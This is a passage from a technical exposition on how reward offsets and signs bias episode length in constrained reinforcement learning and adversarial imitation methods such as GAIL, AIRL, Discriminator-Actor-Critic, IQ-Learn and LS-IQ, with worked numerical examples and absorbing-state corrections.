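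To see what an offset does, imagine tossing a coin at every step that comes up "continue" with probability $\beta(s,a)$. Choose a random time $T$ with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^T$, counting from zero, and let $B_T$ be one if every coin up to and including that time came up "continue", and zero otherwise. The return under the modified reward and discount, multiplied by $1-\gamma$, equals $\mathbb E[B_T r_T]$. Adding a constant $c$ to the reward gives

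$$
\mathbb E[B_T(r_T+c)]=\mathbb E[B_T r_T]+c\,P(B_T=1).
$$

The offset adds exactly $c$ times the probability of surviving to the random time.

Suppose the designer requires the survival probability to reach some minimum. The usual method multiplies this probability by a number called a *Lagrange multiplier*, adds the result to the objective, and adjusts the multiplier until the agent meets the requirement. By the equation above, the multiplier is a constant added to every reward.

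If the task is to use little effort, and effort $f$ lies between 0 and 1, the reward can be $1-f$. The 1 already rewards survival before anyone adds a multiplier. Control as inference would normally require subtracting the maximum reward, which turns $1-f$ into $-f$ and removes this incentive. For example, a robot might choose between walking within its limits at an effort of 0.2 and breaking them with one effortless movement that has a continuation probability of zero. Walking scores 0.8 with the reward $1-f$ but −0.2 with $-f$. Breaking the limits scores 0 with either reward, so it is the better option with $-f$.

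Milosevic and colleagues therefore assume rewards of zero or more, and build a different probability model around them. Since positive rewards can make the partition function infinite when a model exponentiates their sum up to a random end, they exponentiate only the reward at the random time:

$$
\psi=\exp\left(\frac{B_T\,r_T}{\alpha(1-\gamma)}\right).
$$

If no reward exceeds $R_{\max}$, this weight cannot exceed $\exp\big(R_{\max}/(\alpha(1-\gamma))\big)$, however long the trajectory is. With $R_{\max}=1$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\alpha=1$, the limit is $e^{100}$. Dividing every weight by this limit would make each one a valid probability without favouring any episode length.

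A drawback of this solution is that the exact posterior generally differs from the one that the sum of rewards would give, as Milosevic and colleagues acknowledge. Their algorithms use only the variational objective, in which the average of the single scaled reward equals the return they aim to maximise.

### Which decisions to charge for after failure

The variational objective also charges the agent for departing from the action prior, so one has to decide whether the charges continue after a coin has come up "stop". Milosevic and colleagues derive both options. Under the *absorbing-state* reading, failure ends the agent's decisions, and later actions cost nothing. Under *virtual termination*, failure ends the rewards, but the agent keeps acting and paying for its choices. With $D_t$ for the divergence of the policy from the prior at step $t$, the total charges are

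$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{absorbing state:}\quad & \alpha\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\Big(\prod_{k<t}\beta_k\Big)D_t\Big],\\
\text{virtual termination:}\quad & \alpha\,\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t D_t\Big].
\end{aligned}
$$

The product stops one step before $t$ because the agent chooses its action before the coin lands. Both versions therefore apply a penalty to the action that causes the failure.

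Suppose an agent always picks one of four actions with certainty, and the third action it takes has a continuation probability of zero. With a uniform prior, $\alpha=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the absorbing-state version penalizes only three decisions, for a total of about 4.1. Under virtual termination the total penalty is 138.6, the same as if the agent had never failed, so failing early reduces the penalty only in the absorbing-state version.

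One can drop the uniform prior under virtual termination without affecting behaviour, because it contributes $\alpha\log|\mathcal A|/(1-\gamma)$ for every policy. Under the absorbing-state reading, its contribution grows with the number of decisions the agent survives to make. Milosevic and colleagues call this contribution a *living cost* and prove with a small example that leaving it out can change the best policy.

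The example has one state and two actions. Continuing has a reward of 0.4 and a continuation probability of one, while stopping has a reward of 0 and a continuation probability of zero. If $p$ is the probability of continuing, the objective is

$$
\frac{0.4\,p+\mathcal H(p)-\log 2}{1-0.9\,p}
$$

with $\gamma=0.9$ and $\alpha=1$. The best $p$ is 0.707. Without the $\log2$ it is 0.984, which raises the average number of decisions before stopping from 3.4 to more than 60.

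The effect was less consistent in larger tasks. Milosevic and colleagues based one algorithm for the absorbing-state reading on soft actor-critic. They trained it with and without the living cost on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks that score reward and safety violations separately. Without the living cost, a four-legged robot's return fell from 2,779 to 1,895, though the second figure was uncertain by up to 838. A running robot's return rose slightly, from 2,608 to 2,722. Both robots stayed within the safety limit with and without the living cost.

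A high survival probability does not guarantee a low total violation. With $\lambda=1$, suppose a policy commits a violation of 10 at the first step of one run in ten, and no other violations. Its survival probability is about 0.9 and its average total violation is 1. If the rare violation were 1,000, the survival probability would still be about 0.9, but the average would be 100. Safety Gymnasium limits the total violation. On two of the eight tasks that Milosevic and colleagues chose from it, neither their two algorithms nor any competing method met the limit after a million steps.

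### Walking without a tuned multiplier

In the main experiments, Milosevic and colleagues trained three simulated humanoids, with 18, 22 and 90 muscles, to walk. The reward was one minus a measure of muscle effort. Limits on walking speed, ground force, joint torque and the number of active muscles determined the continuation probability. They used virtual termination, meaning that breaking a limit did not stop the simulation, and set the multiplier to zero throughout.

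They compared this with *effort weight adaptation*, an earlier method that keeps changing the penalty on effort during training. A score from 0 to 100 measured how closely each gait matched recordings of healthy people. Neither method trained on that score. The table gives the best average over three runs, and when in training it occurred:

| Humanoid | Fixed reward, 1 − effort | Adapted effort weight |
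|---|---|---|
| 18 muscles | 75.9, at 4 million steps | 75.8, at 20 million |
| 22 muscles | 70.1, at 31 million steps | 69.3, at 41 million |
| 90 muscles | 62.9, at 21 million steps | 64.6, at 90 million |

The gaits were about equally realistic, and training with the fixed reward was steadier. Milosevic and colleagues warn against treating the step counts as a measure of learning speed, because the score can peak early and then decline.

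They also checked whether a stronger incentive would have improved survival. They trained a second set of policies for the 22-muscle humanoid on survival alone, which is what the objective approaches as the offset grows without limit. The survival probability was 0.683, compared with 0.691 under the original reward, and violations per step rose from 0.082 to 0.111. A larger offset would therefore probably not have helped on this model.

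Milosevic and colleagues did not train a walker without the 1 in the reward, so only the derivation supports the claim that it is needed. Fixing the multiplier did not eliminate tuning either. They searched extensively for the limits that gave the most human-like gait, and the limit on lower-back torque had to differ between models.

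## How the sign of a learned reward biases adversarial imitation

A designer who writes a reward by hand can check whether its offset favours long or short episodes. In *adversarial imitation learning*, an algorithm instead trains a classifier to tell an imitator's behaviour from an expert's, and a fixed formula turns the classifier's output into a reward for each step. If the imitator receives no reward after an episode ends, the sign of these step rewards can determine whether it gains or loses by ending the episode.

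### Training a policy against a classifier

The best-known version comes from Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, and usually goes by the initials GAIL. It needs recorded expert trajectories, an initial policy, and a classifier called the *discriminator*. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its states and actions.
2. Adjust the discriminator so that it separates these records from the expert's more accurately.
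3. Score the policy's actions with the new discriminator, and change the policy slightly to improve its total score.

The third step limits how much the policy can change in one update, because the scores are noisy. Training has succeeded when the discriminator can no longer distinguish the two sets of records.

Let $\rho_E(s,a)$ be the share of the expert's steps that consist of action $a$ in state $s$, and $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ the same share for the imitator. If the discriminator trains on equal amounts of data from both, the best possible estimate of the probability that a step came from the expert is

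$$
D(s,a)=\frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a)+\rho_\pi(s,a)},\qquad h=\log\frac{D}{1-D}=\log\frac{\rho_E}{\rho_\pi}.
$$

The *logit* $h$ is positive for steps that the expert takes more often than the imitator does.

The meaning of $D$ varies between papers. Ho and Ermon define it as the probability that a step came from the imitator, and their policy minimises $\log D$. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) define it as the probability that a step came from the expert, and warn that some earlier work does the opposite. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) give a training objective in which $D$ is the imitator's probability, but their rewards make sense only if it is the expert's.

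Mixing the two conventions for $D$ gives higher rewards to steps that are less likely to be the expert's. If $D$ is the probability that a step is the expert's, Ho and Ermon's reward is $-\log(1-D)$, which gives 2.30 to a step that is 90 per cent likely to be the expert's. Someone who used $-\log D$ from their paper without adjusting for the changed meaning of $D$ would give that step 0.11, and would give 2.30 to a step that is only 10 per cent likely to be the expert's.

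The name GAIL is also ambiguous. From here on, $D$ is the probability that a step came from the expert. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, use GAIL for a policy that maximises $\log D$. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, use it for $-\log(1-D)$ and call $\log D$ "GAIL-heuristic". These two rewards have opposite signs.

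### Four formulas and their signs

| Reward | Range | exp(reward) | Reward at $D=1/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log(1-D)$ | always positive | $1/(1-D)$, always above 1 | +0.69 |
| $\log D$ | always negative | $D$ | −0.69 |
| $\log D-\log(1-D)$ | any number | $D/(1-D)$, above 1 if $D>1/2$ | 0 |
| $-h\,e^{h}$ | at most $1/e\approx0.37$ | at most 1.44 | 0 |

The third formula, which equals $h$, comes from the AIRL algorithm in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017). Ghasemipour and colleagues introduced the fourth and called their algorithm FAIRL.

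The FAIRL reward peaks at $h=-1$, where $D$ is about 0.27. It falls to −2.7 at $h=1$ and about −60 at $h=3$, so it penalises steps that the expert takes more often than the imitator. Despite this penalty, the average reward with an optimal discriminator is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the imitator's steps from the expert's, so it is highest when the two match. Ghasemipour and colleagues interpret the effect as covering the expert's behaviour from the outside inwards. They limit $h$ to between −10 and 10, which still allows a penalty of about 220,000 for a single step.

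Of the standard reward formulas, only $\log D$ meets the requirement of control as inference without modification. Its exponential is $D$, so the probability that a step was optimal is the probability that it came from the expert, and a trajectory's weight is multiplied by the product of these probabilities. Each extra step multiplies that product by a number below one, so $\log D$ always penalises staying in the episode. At $D=1/2$, ten extra steps divide the product by 1,024. With $-\log(1-D)$ they multiply it by 1,024, and with $\log D-\log(1-D)$, which can take either sign, they leave it unchanged.

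Without a cap, $-\log(1-D)$ has no maximum to subtract, because it grows without limit as $D$ approaches one. If $h$ cannot exceed 10, the maximum is about 10, and subtracting it changes the reward at $D=1/2$ from +0.69 to −9.31. This penalises each such step over 13 times as heavily as $\log D$ does.

In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) obtain, without training a discriminator, a reward that can be positive or negative. They fit a policy to the demonstrations, divide its probability for each action by a uniform policy's, and multiply the logarithm of this ratio by a temperature. In states like those in the demonstrations, the reward is positive for correct actions and negative for incorrect ones, while in unfamiliar states it is zero for every action.

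Bounding a reward does not by itself remove the bias. *Unlocking the Potential of Soft Actor-Critic for Imitation Learning* (2025) keeps an imitation reward for robot locomotion between 0 and 1, so this part of the reward never penalises a further step. Chirra and colleagues had a language model propose and combine reward formulas, and their search produced $\tfrac12\sigma(h)(\tanh h+1)$, where $\sigma(h)$ equals $D$, which also lies between 0 and 1. This reward is only 0.004 at $h=-1.8$, which they associate with nearly random behaviour, but 0.25 at $D=1/2$. At 0.25 per step and with $\gamma=0.99$, an imitator that never ended its episode would collect a discounted total of 25.

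### What remains at perfect imitation

If the imitator matches the expert exactly, $D$ is 1/2 at every step either of them takes. Fu and colleagues point out that such a discriminator is useless as a reward function, because it gives every state and action the same score. The reward is then a constant offset of +0.69, −0.69 or 0 per step, depending on the formula.

Ho and Ermon's derivation allows only negative costs, so every reward is positive. It also assumes an endless discounted task, where a constant offset is harmless because it adds the same amount to every return. At $\gamma=0.99$, an offset of 0.69 adds 69. But if the imitator can end the episode and earns nothing afterwards, it collects only 6.6 of that 69 by stopping after ten steps. The offset then creates a *survival bias*, a push to prolong episodes that comes from the reward's sign or offset rather than the task. A negative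 offset creates a *termination bias*, a push to end episodes early.

The same assumption appears in the derivation by Ghasemipour and colleagues. Their general method for matching an expert produces the reward $\log\rho_E-\log\rho_\pi-1$, while AIRL's reward has no −1. They treat the two as equivalent and explain in a footnote that the extra term is constant if the horizon is fixed or the probability of termination is constant. If the policy influences when the episode ends, the −1 introduces a termination bias, and the two rewards can lead to different behaviour. Orsini and colleagues likewise interpret these rewards as measures of distance from the expert only for episodes of equal length.

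### A loop that beats the expert

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the survival bias with three states. From state 1 the agent can only move to state 2. From state 2 it can move to the goal, which ends the episode, or back to state 1. The expert reaches the goal in two steps, while the imitator returns to state 1 once and takes four.

Let $r_1$ be the reward for moving from state 1 to state 2, and $r_g$ the reward for moving to the goal. The expert never goes back, so $D$ is close to zero for that move and $-\log(1-D)$ is too. The returns are

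$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{expert:}\quad & r_1+\gamma r_g,\\
\text{loop:}\quad & r_1+\gamma\cdot0+\gamma^2r_1+\gamma^3r_g.
\end{aligned}
$$

The loop loses only if

$$
r_1<\frac{1-\gamma^2}{\gamma}\,r_g,
$$

which at $\gamma=0.99$ means that $r_1$ must be less than 0.0201 times $r_g$.

The discriminator's rewards fall far short of that. Moves from state 1 to state 2 make up half of the expert's steps and half of the imitator's, so $D=1/2$ and $r_1=0.69$. Moves to the goal make up half of the expert's steps but a quarter of the imitator's, so $D=2/3$ and $r_g=1.10$. The paper gives 0.3 and 0.477 because it uses base-10 logarithms, which changes neither the ratio nor the conclusion. The loop returns 2.44 and the expert's path returns 1.78. The expert's path would return more than the loop only at a discount factor below about 0.73.

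Further training of the discriminator may not correct this. Suppose the imitator never leaves the loop. Half of its steps are still moves from state 1 to state 2, so $r_1$ stays at 0.69, and looping for ever from state 2 is worth 34.5. Only the expert now moves to the goal, so training raises $r_g$, but if $h$ cannot exceed 10, $r_g$ stops at about 10 and looping is still worth more. To make the imitator leave, $1-D$ for the move to the goal would have to fall to about $10^{-15}$.

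The reward $\log D$ avoids this problem, but fails when the expert's task is to keep going. Suppose the expert always stays in one state, and an imitator can either stay or leave. If the imitator leaves with probability $q$ at each step, staying has $D=1/(2-q)$ and a reward of $-\log(2-q)$. The expert never leaves, so leaving gets the lowest reward the cap allows, again about $-10$.

At $\gamma=0.99$, staying for ever and leaving at once give the same return if $\log(2-q)=0.1$, so $q\approx0.89$. If the imitator leaves less often than that, staying earns less than $-0.1$ per step and it gains by leaving more often, while if it leaves more often than that, it gains by staying. At equilibrium its episodes average 1.1 steps, although the expert's never end. The two-signed reward handles this case correctly, because staying earns $-\log(1-q)$, which is never negative, and leaving earns $-10$.

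Kostrikov and colleagues conclude that the algorithm should learn a reward for the absorbing state instead of assuming that it is zero.

### The case for rewards of either sign

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, propose changing the formula instead. They start from an idealised discriminator whose reward is $R$ for the expert's action in each state and zero for any other. The imitator follows the expert until one step before the end, then alternates between a wrong action and an expert action that undoes it. Measured from that point, finishing is worth $R$, while looping for ever is worth

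$$
\gamma R+\gamma^3R+\gamma^5R+\dots=\frac{\gamma R}{1-\gamma^2}.
$$

Looping is at least as good as finishing if $\gamma\ge1-\gamma^2$, or $\gamma\ge0.618$. At $\gamma=0.99$ it is worth about 50 times as much.

A single detour is enough to produce this result, even without an endless loop. A detour followed by the goal is worth $0+\gamma R+\gamma^2R$, which equals $R$ at the same discount factor, 0.618. The problem can therefore appear when the time limit leaves only two spare steps. In practice, wrong actions also earn some reward under $-\log(1-D)$, which makes the detour even more attractive.

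If wrong actions instead earn $-R$, looping has a discounted return of $-R+\gamma R-\gamma^2R+\dots=-R/(1+\gamma)$. This is negative, so finishing is better at every discount factor. Ending the episode early with a wrong action is also worse than finishing, because the last reward is $-R$ instead of the expert's $+R$. Jena and colleagues call rewards that can take either sign "neutral" and recommend $\log D-\log(1-D)$.

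The argument depends heavily on the rewards and penalties being equal. If a wrong action costs $P$, looping is worth $(\gamma R-P)/(1-\gamma^2)$, and finishing wins only if

$$
P>(\gamma^2+\gamma-1)R.
$$

At $\gamma=0.99$ the penalty must exceed 97 per cent of the reward. A discriminator's outputs need not be symmetric around $D=1/2$, even though the formula is. If the discriminator gives expert actions $D=0.8$ and wrong actions $D=0.3$, the rewards are 1.39 and −0.85, and looping is worth 26.

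Jena and colleagues also assume that each wrong action takes only one expert action to undo. On a slope where one slip carries the robot back two squares, it can earn $R$ twice while climbing back up. If each expert action earns $R$ and each slip earns $-R$, repeating this loop forever at $\gamma=0.99$ is worth 33 times as much as finishing. The loop is worth more than finishing at any discount factor above about 0.81.

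These counterexamples keep the discriminator fixed, as the original argument does. Retraining it helps the two-signed reward. With an optimal discriminator, the average reward over the imitator's own steps is

$$
\mathbb E_{\rho_\pi}[h]=\mathbb E_{\rho_\pi}\Big[\log\frac{\rho_E}{\rho_\pi}\Big]=-\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi\,\|\,\rho_E)\le0.
$$

A loop that fills nearly all of the imitator's steps therefore cannot keep a positive average reward once the discriminator has adapted to the imitator's current behaviour. In the three-state example, an imitator that loops forever receives 0 for one move and −10 for the other, while reaching the goal gives +10, so leaving the loop is better. This identity is a stronger reason to prefer the two-signed reward than the idealised comparison, but it gives no protection before the discriminator has adapted.

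### Why the two-signed reward starts out negative

The same identity implies that the average reward is zero only when imitation is perfect and negative otherwise, so an imitator that behaves very differently from the expert receives a large negative reward per step on average. Kostrikov and colleagues observe that the discriminator easily distinguishes an untrained policy from the expert early in training, so agents often learn to end the episode instead of imitating the expert.

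Suppose every step that an untrained walking robot can manage has $D=0.1$, which gives a reward of −2.2. At $\gamma=0.99$, staying upright for 100 steps gives a return of −139. Falling over at once gives a higher return, even if it incurs the largest penalty the cap allows, −10.

Jena and colleagues' argument against termination bias does not cover this case, because it compares the expert's complete path with one that matches it until the last step. An untrained imitator cannot yet follow the expert that far. If it picks at random among four actions, only one of which is the expert's, it earns $-R/2$ per step on average. Its expected return is $-50R$ if it continues this way forever, but only $-R$ if it ends the episode immediately with a wrong action.

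Individual steps can have positive rewards even when the average is negative. $h$ is positive on steps that the expert takes more often than the imitator, and these steps can encourage the imitator to keep going if it comes across them. Whether it finds them before it learns to fall over depends on exploration. In a small video game, Chirra and colleagues found that much of the training data had a log ratio between −1 and 0. At −0.5, the middle of that range, the two-signed reward is −0.5, $\log D$ is −0.97 and $-\log(1-D)$ is +0.47.

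A weaker discriminator reduces the early penalty. Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, explain that a discriminator can trivially separate expert data from the agent's when the training of the discriminator and the policy is out of balance. The remedies they list include a smaller network, noise in the labels, more varied expert data, and a *gradient penalty*, which discourages sharp changes in the output. But if a discriminator receives only some features of each step and is optimal for those features, the average two-signed reward is still minus a divergence, now between the distributions of those features, so it moves closer to zero without becoming positive.

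Some of these choices also shift the reward at perfect imitation. If noise lowers the average label for expert data from 1 to 0.9, the best discriminator gives $D=0.45$ when the imitator matches the expert, and the two-signed reward is −0.20 per step. Training on twice as much data from the imitator as from the expert subtracts $\log2\approx0.69$ from every logit. This exact constant offset makes the two-signed reward, which is meant to be neutral, as negative at perfect imitation as $\log D$ is with balanced data.

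The algorithm that trains the policy can push the other way. Fu and colleagues build the policy into the discriminator:

$$
D=\frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)}+\pi(a|s)},\qquad \log D-\log(1-D)=f(s,a)-\log\pi(a|s).
$$

The reward $f-\log\pi$ already contains an entropy bonus at a temperature of one, because the average of $-\log\pi$ is the policy's entropy. At the optimum, $f$ is the logarithm of the expert's action probability, so the two terms cancel. For an expert that chooses evenly among four actions, they are −1.39 and +1.39. Training the policy with soft actor-critic adds a second entropy bonus that no other term cancels. This bonus favours longer episodes if the set of actions is finite.

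Fu and colleagues want to reuse the learned reward in environments with different dynamics, so they split $f$ into a reward and a shaping term:

$$
f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma\varphi(s')-\varphi(s).
$$

Shaping by a constant potential adds a constant to the reward, so a change in $\varphi$ can cancel an offset in $g$, and training the discriminator leaves that offset undetermined. Fu and colleagues accordingly prove that $g$ recovers the true reward up to a constant in deterministic environments where that reward depends only on the state. If an agent can end its task, training it on $g$ alone could therefore teach it either to hurry or to linger, depending on a constant that the demonstrations did not determine.

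## How absorbing-state corrections work and where they fail

Survival bias and termination bias have the same cause in adversarial imitation. Most reinforcement learning code sets the value after a terminal state to zero. A designer who writes the rewards by hand can account for that zero, but a discriminator only compares the expert's steps with the imitator's, so its scores have no fixed relation to it. Kostrikov and colleagues propose giving the absorbing state its own learned reward.

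### Why a reward after the end cancels the offset

Suppose the absorbing state gives a reward of $r_a$ at every step for ever, so that its value is $r_a/(1-\gamma)$. A trajectory that ends after $T$ steps then has the return

$$
\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t+\gamma^T\frac{r_a}{1-\gamma}.
$$

Adding $c$ to every reward, including $r_a$, changes this by

$$
c\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}+\gamma^T\frac{c}{1-\gamma}=\frac{c}{1-\gamma}.
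$$

If $c$ is also added to the rewards after the episode ends, the value of every state and action changes by $c/(1-\gamma)$, regardless of $T$. A policy that depends only on differences between values therefore stays the same. In the earlier example, subtracting 10 from every reward made a robot jump into a pit. If the subtraction continues after the end, walking to the goal returns −990.7 and jumping into the pit returns −1,050, which is the same gap of 59.3 as before the subtraction.

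The proof covers ordinary reinforcement learning and the variational version of control as inference. But under the exact posterior, a constant offset still changes the effective discount factor when discounting is treated as a chance of stopping.

Setting $c=-r_a$ shows that, with the correction, the agent behaves as if each step before the end earned $r_t-r_a$ and each step afterwards earned zero. Only the difference between a step's reward and the absorbing state's reward can make a longer episode attractive.

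### The Discriminator-Actor-Critic procedure

Kostrikov and colleagues call their algorithm Discriminator-Actor-Critic. It obtains $r_a$ from the discriminator by changing the recorded data:

1. Add one number to every state, an indicator that is 0 for ordinary states and 1 for the absorbing state. Set all the other entries of the absorbing state to zero.
2. In each expert episode that reached a terminal state, redirect the last transition so that it leads to the absorbing state.
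3. Append one transition from the absorbing state to itself. Orsini and colleagues give it an action of zero.
4. Run the current policy for an episode, treat its record in the same way, and add it to a store of past transitions, the *replay buffer*.
5. Train the discriminator on batches from the buffer and from the expert, with the absorbing transitions among them.
6. Draw transitions from the buffer, compute their rewards with the latest discriminator, and update the critic and the policy. Then return to step 4.

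Without the indicator, a vector of zeros could also describe an ordinary state, such as a robot at rest at the origin.

In step 6 the critic learns by *bootstrapping*, which means using its own estimate of the next state's value as part of the target. The targets at the end of an episode are

$$
Q(s_T,a_T)\leftarrow r(s_T,a_T)+\gamma Q(s_a),\qquad Q(s_a)\leftarrow r_a+\gamma Q(s_a),
$$

where $s_a$ is the absorbing state. Repeating the second update brings $Q(s_a)$ to $r_a/(1-\gamma)$.

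The score that the absorbing state receives depends on how long episodes last. Each true ending adds one self-transition, so if all episodes end and their average length is $\bar T$, the absorbing state makes up $1/(\bar T+1)$ of the data. If all transitions are equally likely to enter a batch, the best discriminator's logit there is

$$
h(s_a)=\log\frac{\bar T_\pi+1}{\bar T_E+1},
$$

with $\bar T_\pi$ for the imitator's episodes in the buffer and $\bar T_E$ for the expert's. An imitator that takes longer than the expert therefore finds a higher reward in the absorbing state, and one that stops too early finds a lower one.

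This correction fixes the three-state example, where under the always-positive reward $-\log(1-D)$ going round the loop once returned 2.44 and the expert's path returned 1.78. With the extra transitions in the data, the move from state 1 to state 2 earns 0.61, and the move to the goal and each step in the absorbing state earn 0.98. At $\gamma=0.99$, the expert's path now returns 97.7 and the loop returns 96.4.

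An imitator that loops forever has a stronger reason to end the episode. Its data contain no absorbing state, so the discriminator gives that state the highest score the cap allows, about 10, which makes finishing the episode worth about 1,000.

The always-negative reward $\log D$ also works when the expert never stops. In that case only the imitator's data contain the absorbing state, so leaving gives a return of about −1,000, while staying forever gives at least −69. At perfect imitation, every step and the absorbing state earn the same reward, and by the proof above this constant has no effect.

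### Terminations and truncations in code

The procedure redirects a last transition only if the episode reached a terminal state, so the critic's target depends on how the run stopped:

| How the run stopped | Critic's target for the last step | Extra self-transition |
|---|---|---|
| Termination, without the correction | $r$ | no |
| Termination, with the correction | $r+\gamma Q(s_a)$ | yes |
| Truncation | $r+\gamma V(s')$ | no |

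Confusing time limits with true terminations can reverse what the imitator learns. Suppose an expert robot walks until a limit of 1,000 steps and never falls. If the code adds absorbing states to the expert's recordings but correctly leaves them out of the imitator's truncated runs, an imitator that has learned to walk produces no absorbing states. The discriminator then learns to classify absorbing states as expert data. If the reward is the discriminator's logit, capped at 10, the imitator would receive roughly 990 in later reward for falling over.

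Treating truncation as termination for both the expert and the imitator is less harmful, but it still weakens the penalty for reaching the absorbing state. If the imitator's episodes average 500 steps, the absorbing state's logit is $\log(501/1001)\approx-0.69$, so reaching it lowers later reward by about 69. With correct handling, the expert's data contain no absorbing state, and the penalty is about 990.

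Gymnasium returns separate flags for termination and truncation. Older data sets that store a single "done" flag lack the information needed for the correction, unless an episode's length or final state shows why it ended.

### Bootstrapping or a closed form

One can skip the self-transition in the critic's training and write the whole future into the last step:

$$
R_T=r(s_T,a_T)+\frac{\gamma\,r_a}{1-\gamma}.
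$$

Kostrikov and colleagues report that this was "much less stable" in practice, but don't give a reason. The multiplier on $r_a$ is a plausible cause. At $\gamma=0.99$ it is 99, so if retraining the discriminator moves $r_a$ by 0.1, the target for every final step jumps by 9.9 at once. Bootstrapping reaches the same value gradually. Even if each update fully replaced the old estimate, covering half the distance would take 69 updates, and fluctuations in the discriminator would partly average out along the way. The drawback is that a lasting change in $r_a$ also takes effect slowly.

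The two methods also differ if the algorithm counts entropy as reward. Actions have no effect in the absorbing state, so the best policy there is uniformly random, and a critic that bootstraps with the entropy bonus values the state at $(r_a+\alpha\log|\mathcal A|)/(1-\gamma)$ for a finite set of actions. Measured against this, each earlier step earns

$$
r_t-r_a+\alpha\big(\mathcal H(\pi(\cdot|s_t))-\log|\mathcal A|\big),
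$$

which is the objective with the uniform action prior restored. The closed form leaves out entropy after the end, so the bonus again favours long episodes. Kostrikov and colleagues avoid the issue by training the policy with TD3, an algorithm that has no entropy bonus.

### Methods that learn values without a separate reward

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, dispense with the discriminator and train a single function, $Q$. The reward is whatever makes $Q$ consistent with itself:

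$$
r_Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')].
$$

They prove that for a fixed policy each reward corresponds to exactly one $Q$, so that searching over $Q$ loses nothing. The derivation assumes an endless discounted task. For tasks that end, the method uses an indicator $\nu$, which is one if the next state is terminal and zero otherwise:

$$
r_Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)-(1-\nu)\,\gamma\,\mathbb E[V(s')].
$$

This sets the value of a state in which the agent never acts to zero, replacing a meaningless estimate. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023) point out in *LS-IQ* that the zero brings back the old bias, even though the method has no explicit reward formula whose sign one could inspect.

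In practice, IQ-Learn penalises large squared rewards on both the expert's and the imitator's data. Al-Hafez and colleagues make the effect visible by rewriting the training objective. They show that, when both sets of data have equal weight, the objective amounts to a least-squares problem that pulls $r_Q$ towards $r_{\max}=1/c$ on the expert's steps and towards $r_{\min}=-1/c$ on the imitator's, where $c$ is the strength of the penalty. With $c=0.5$, the targets are 2 and −2.

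If the imitator falls over in a way the expert never does, then with the indicator the implied reward of that last step is $Q$ itself, so training pulls $Q$ towards −2. Ten more clumsy steps at −2 each would give a discounted return of −19.1 at $\gamma=0.99$, so falling at once looks better.

LS-IQ replaces the zero with the absorbing state's value:

$$
r_Q(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[(1-\nu)V(s')+\nu V(s_A)\big],\qquad V(s_A)=\frac{r_A}{1-\gamma}.
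$$

Here $s_A$ is the absorbing state, and $r_A$ is $r_{\max}$ in the expert's data and $r_{\min}$ in the imitator's. The target for a final step becomes

$$
r_{\max}+\gamma\,\frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}=\frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}=200
$$

for the expert, and −200 for the imitator. No sequence of steps can be worth less than −200, so the imitator no longer gains by falling early.

Al-Hafez and colleagues prove that the corresponding update for $Q$ is a contraction and converges to the policy's true values. The proof treats $r_A$ as one fixed number, whereas training gives the same absorbing state two values, depending on whose data the transition came from. When both reach the goal by the same action, the two targets compete. If that action makes up shares $d_E$ and $d_\pi$ of the expert's and the imitator's steps, the least-squares compromise is

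$$
Q=200\,\frac{d_E-d_\pi}{d_E+d_\pi},
$$

which is about 67 if the expert takes the action twice as often, and zero if the shares are equal. An ending that only the imitator produces keeps its −200.

The closed form contains no entropy, so the derivation of LS-IQ moves the entropy bonus into a second critic, though the simplest variant omits that critic. LS-IQ also limits the critic's targets to between −200 and 200.

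Expert recordings that stop at a time limit cause a different problem, because they contain no ending that fixes the scale of $Q$. Al-Hafez and colleagues therefore replace the bootstrapped target on all expert steps with the constant 200, which makes the indicator irrelevant for the expert's data. They acknowledge that this change favours the expert's data and that the method no longer strictly solves the original problem.

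### Changes in newer methods

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *RAPID*, use LS-IQ to train a drone that flies between trees at about 7 metres per second. An episode ends at the goal or in a collision, so terminal states are frequent. They found that bootstrapping the absorbing state's value often caused instability and that computing it in closed form helped, which is the opposite of what Kostrikov and colleagues found.

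The two findings are compatible because the factor of 99 multiplies different quantities. In Discriminator-Actor-Critic, it multiplies a score that changes whenever the discriminator does. In LS-IQ, it multiplies a constant, so the closed form gives a fixed target, while bootstrapping adds estimation error to a value that is already known.

Kim and colleagues also changed the constants. With $r_{\max}=2$ the drone received high rewards on reaching terminal states even when it was dangerously close to obstacles, so they lowered $r_{\max}$ to 0 and kept $r_{\min}$ at −2. At their discount factor of 0.99 this gives:

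| Method | Value after the expert's endings | Value after the imitator's endings |
|---|---|---|
| IQ-Learn | 0 | 0 |
| LS-IQ with targets of ±2 | 200 | −200 |
| RAPID | 0 | −200 |

In RAPID's full objective, the new constants appear only in the terms for terminal transitions, so training still moves the reward for the expert's ordinary steps towards a positive value. By the invariance argument, lowering only the absorbing reward is equivalent to raising the reward for every step before the end. This restores some survival bias, which makes sense for an aircraft that must not crash, but it also weakens the incentive to reach the goal. The LS-IQ baseline in RAPID's tests used bootstrapping and targets of ±2, so the comparison does not separate the effects of the two changes.

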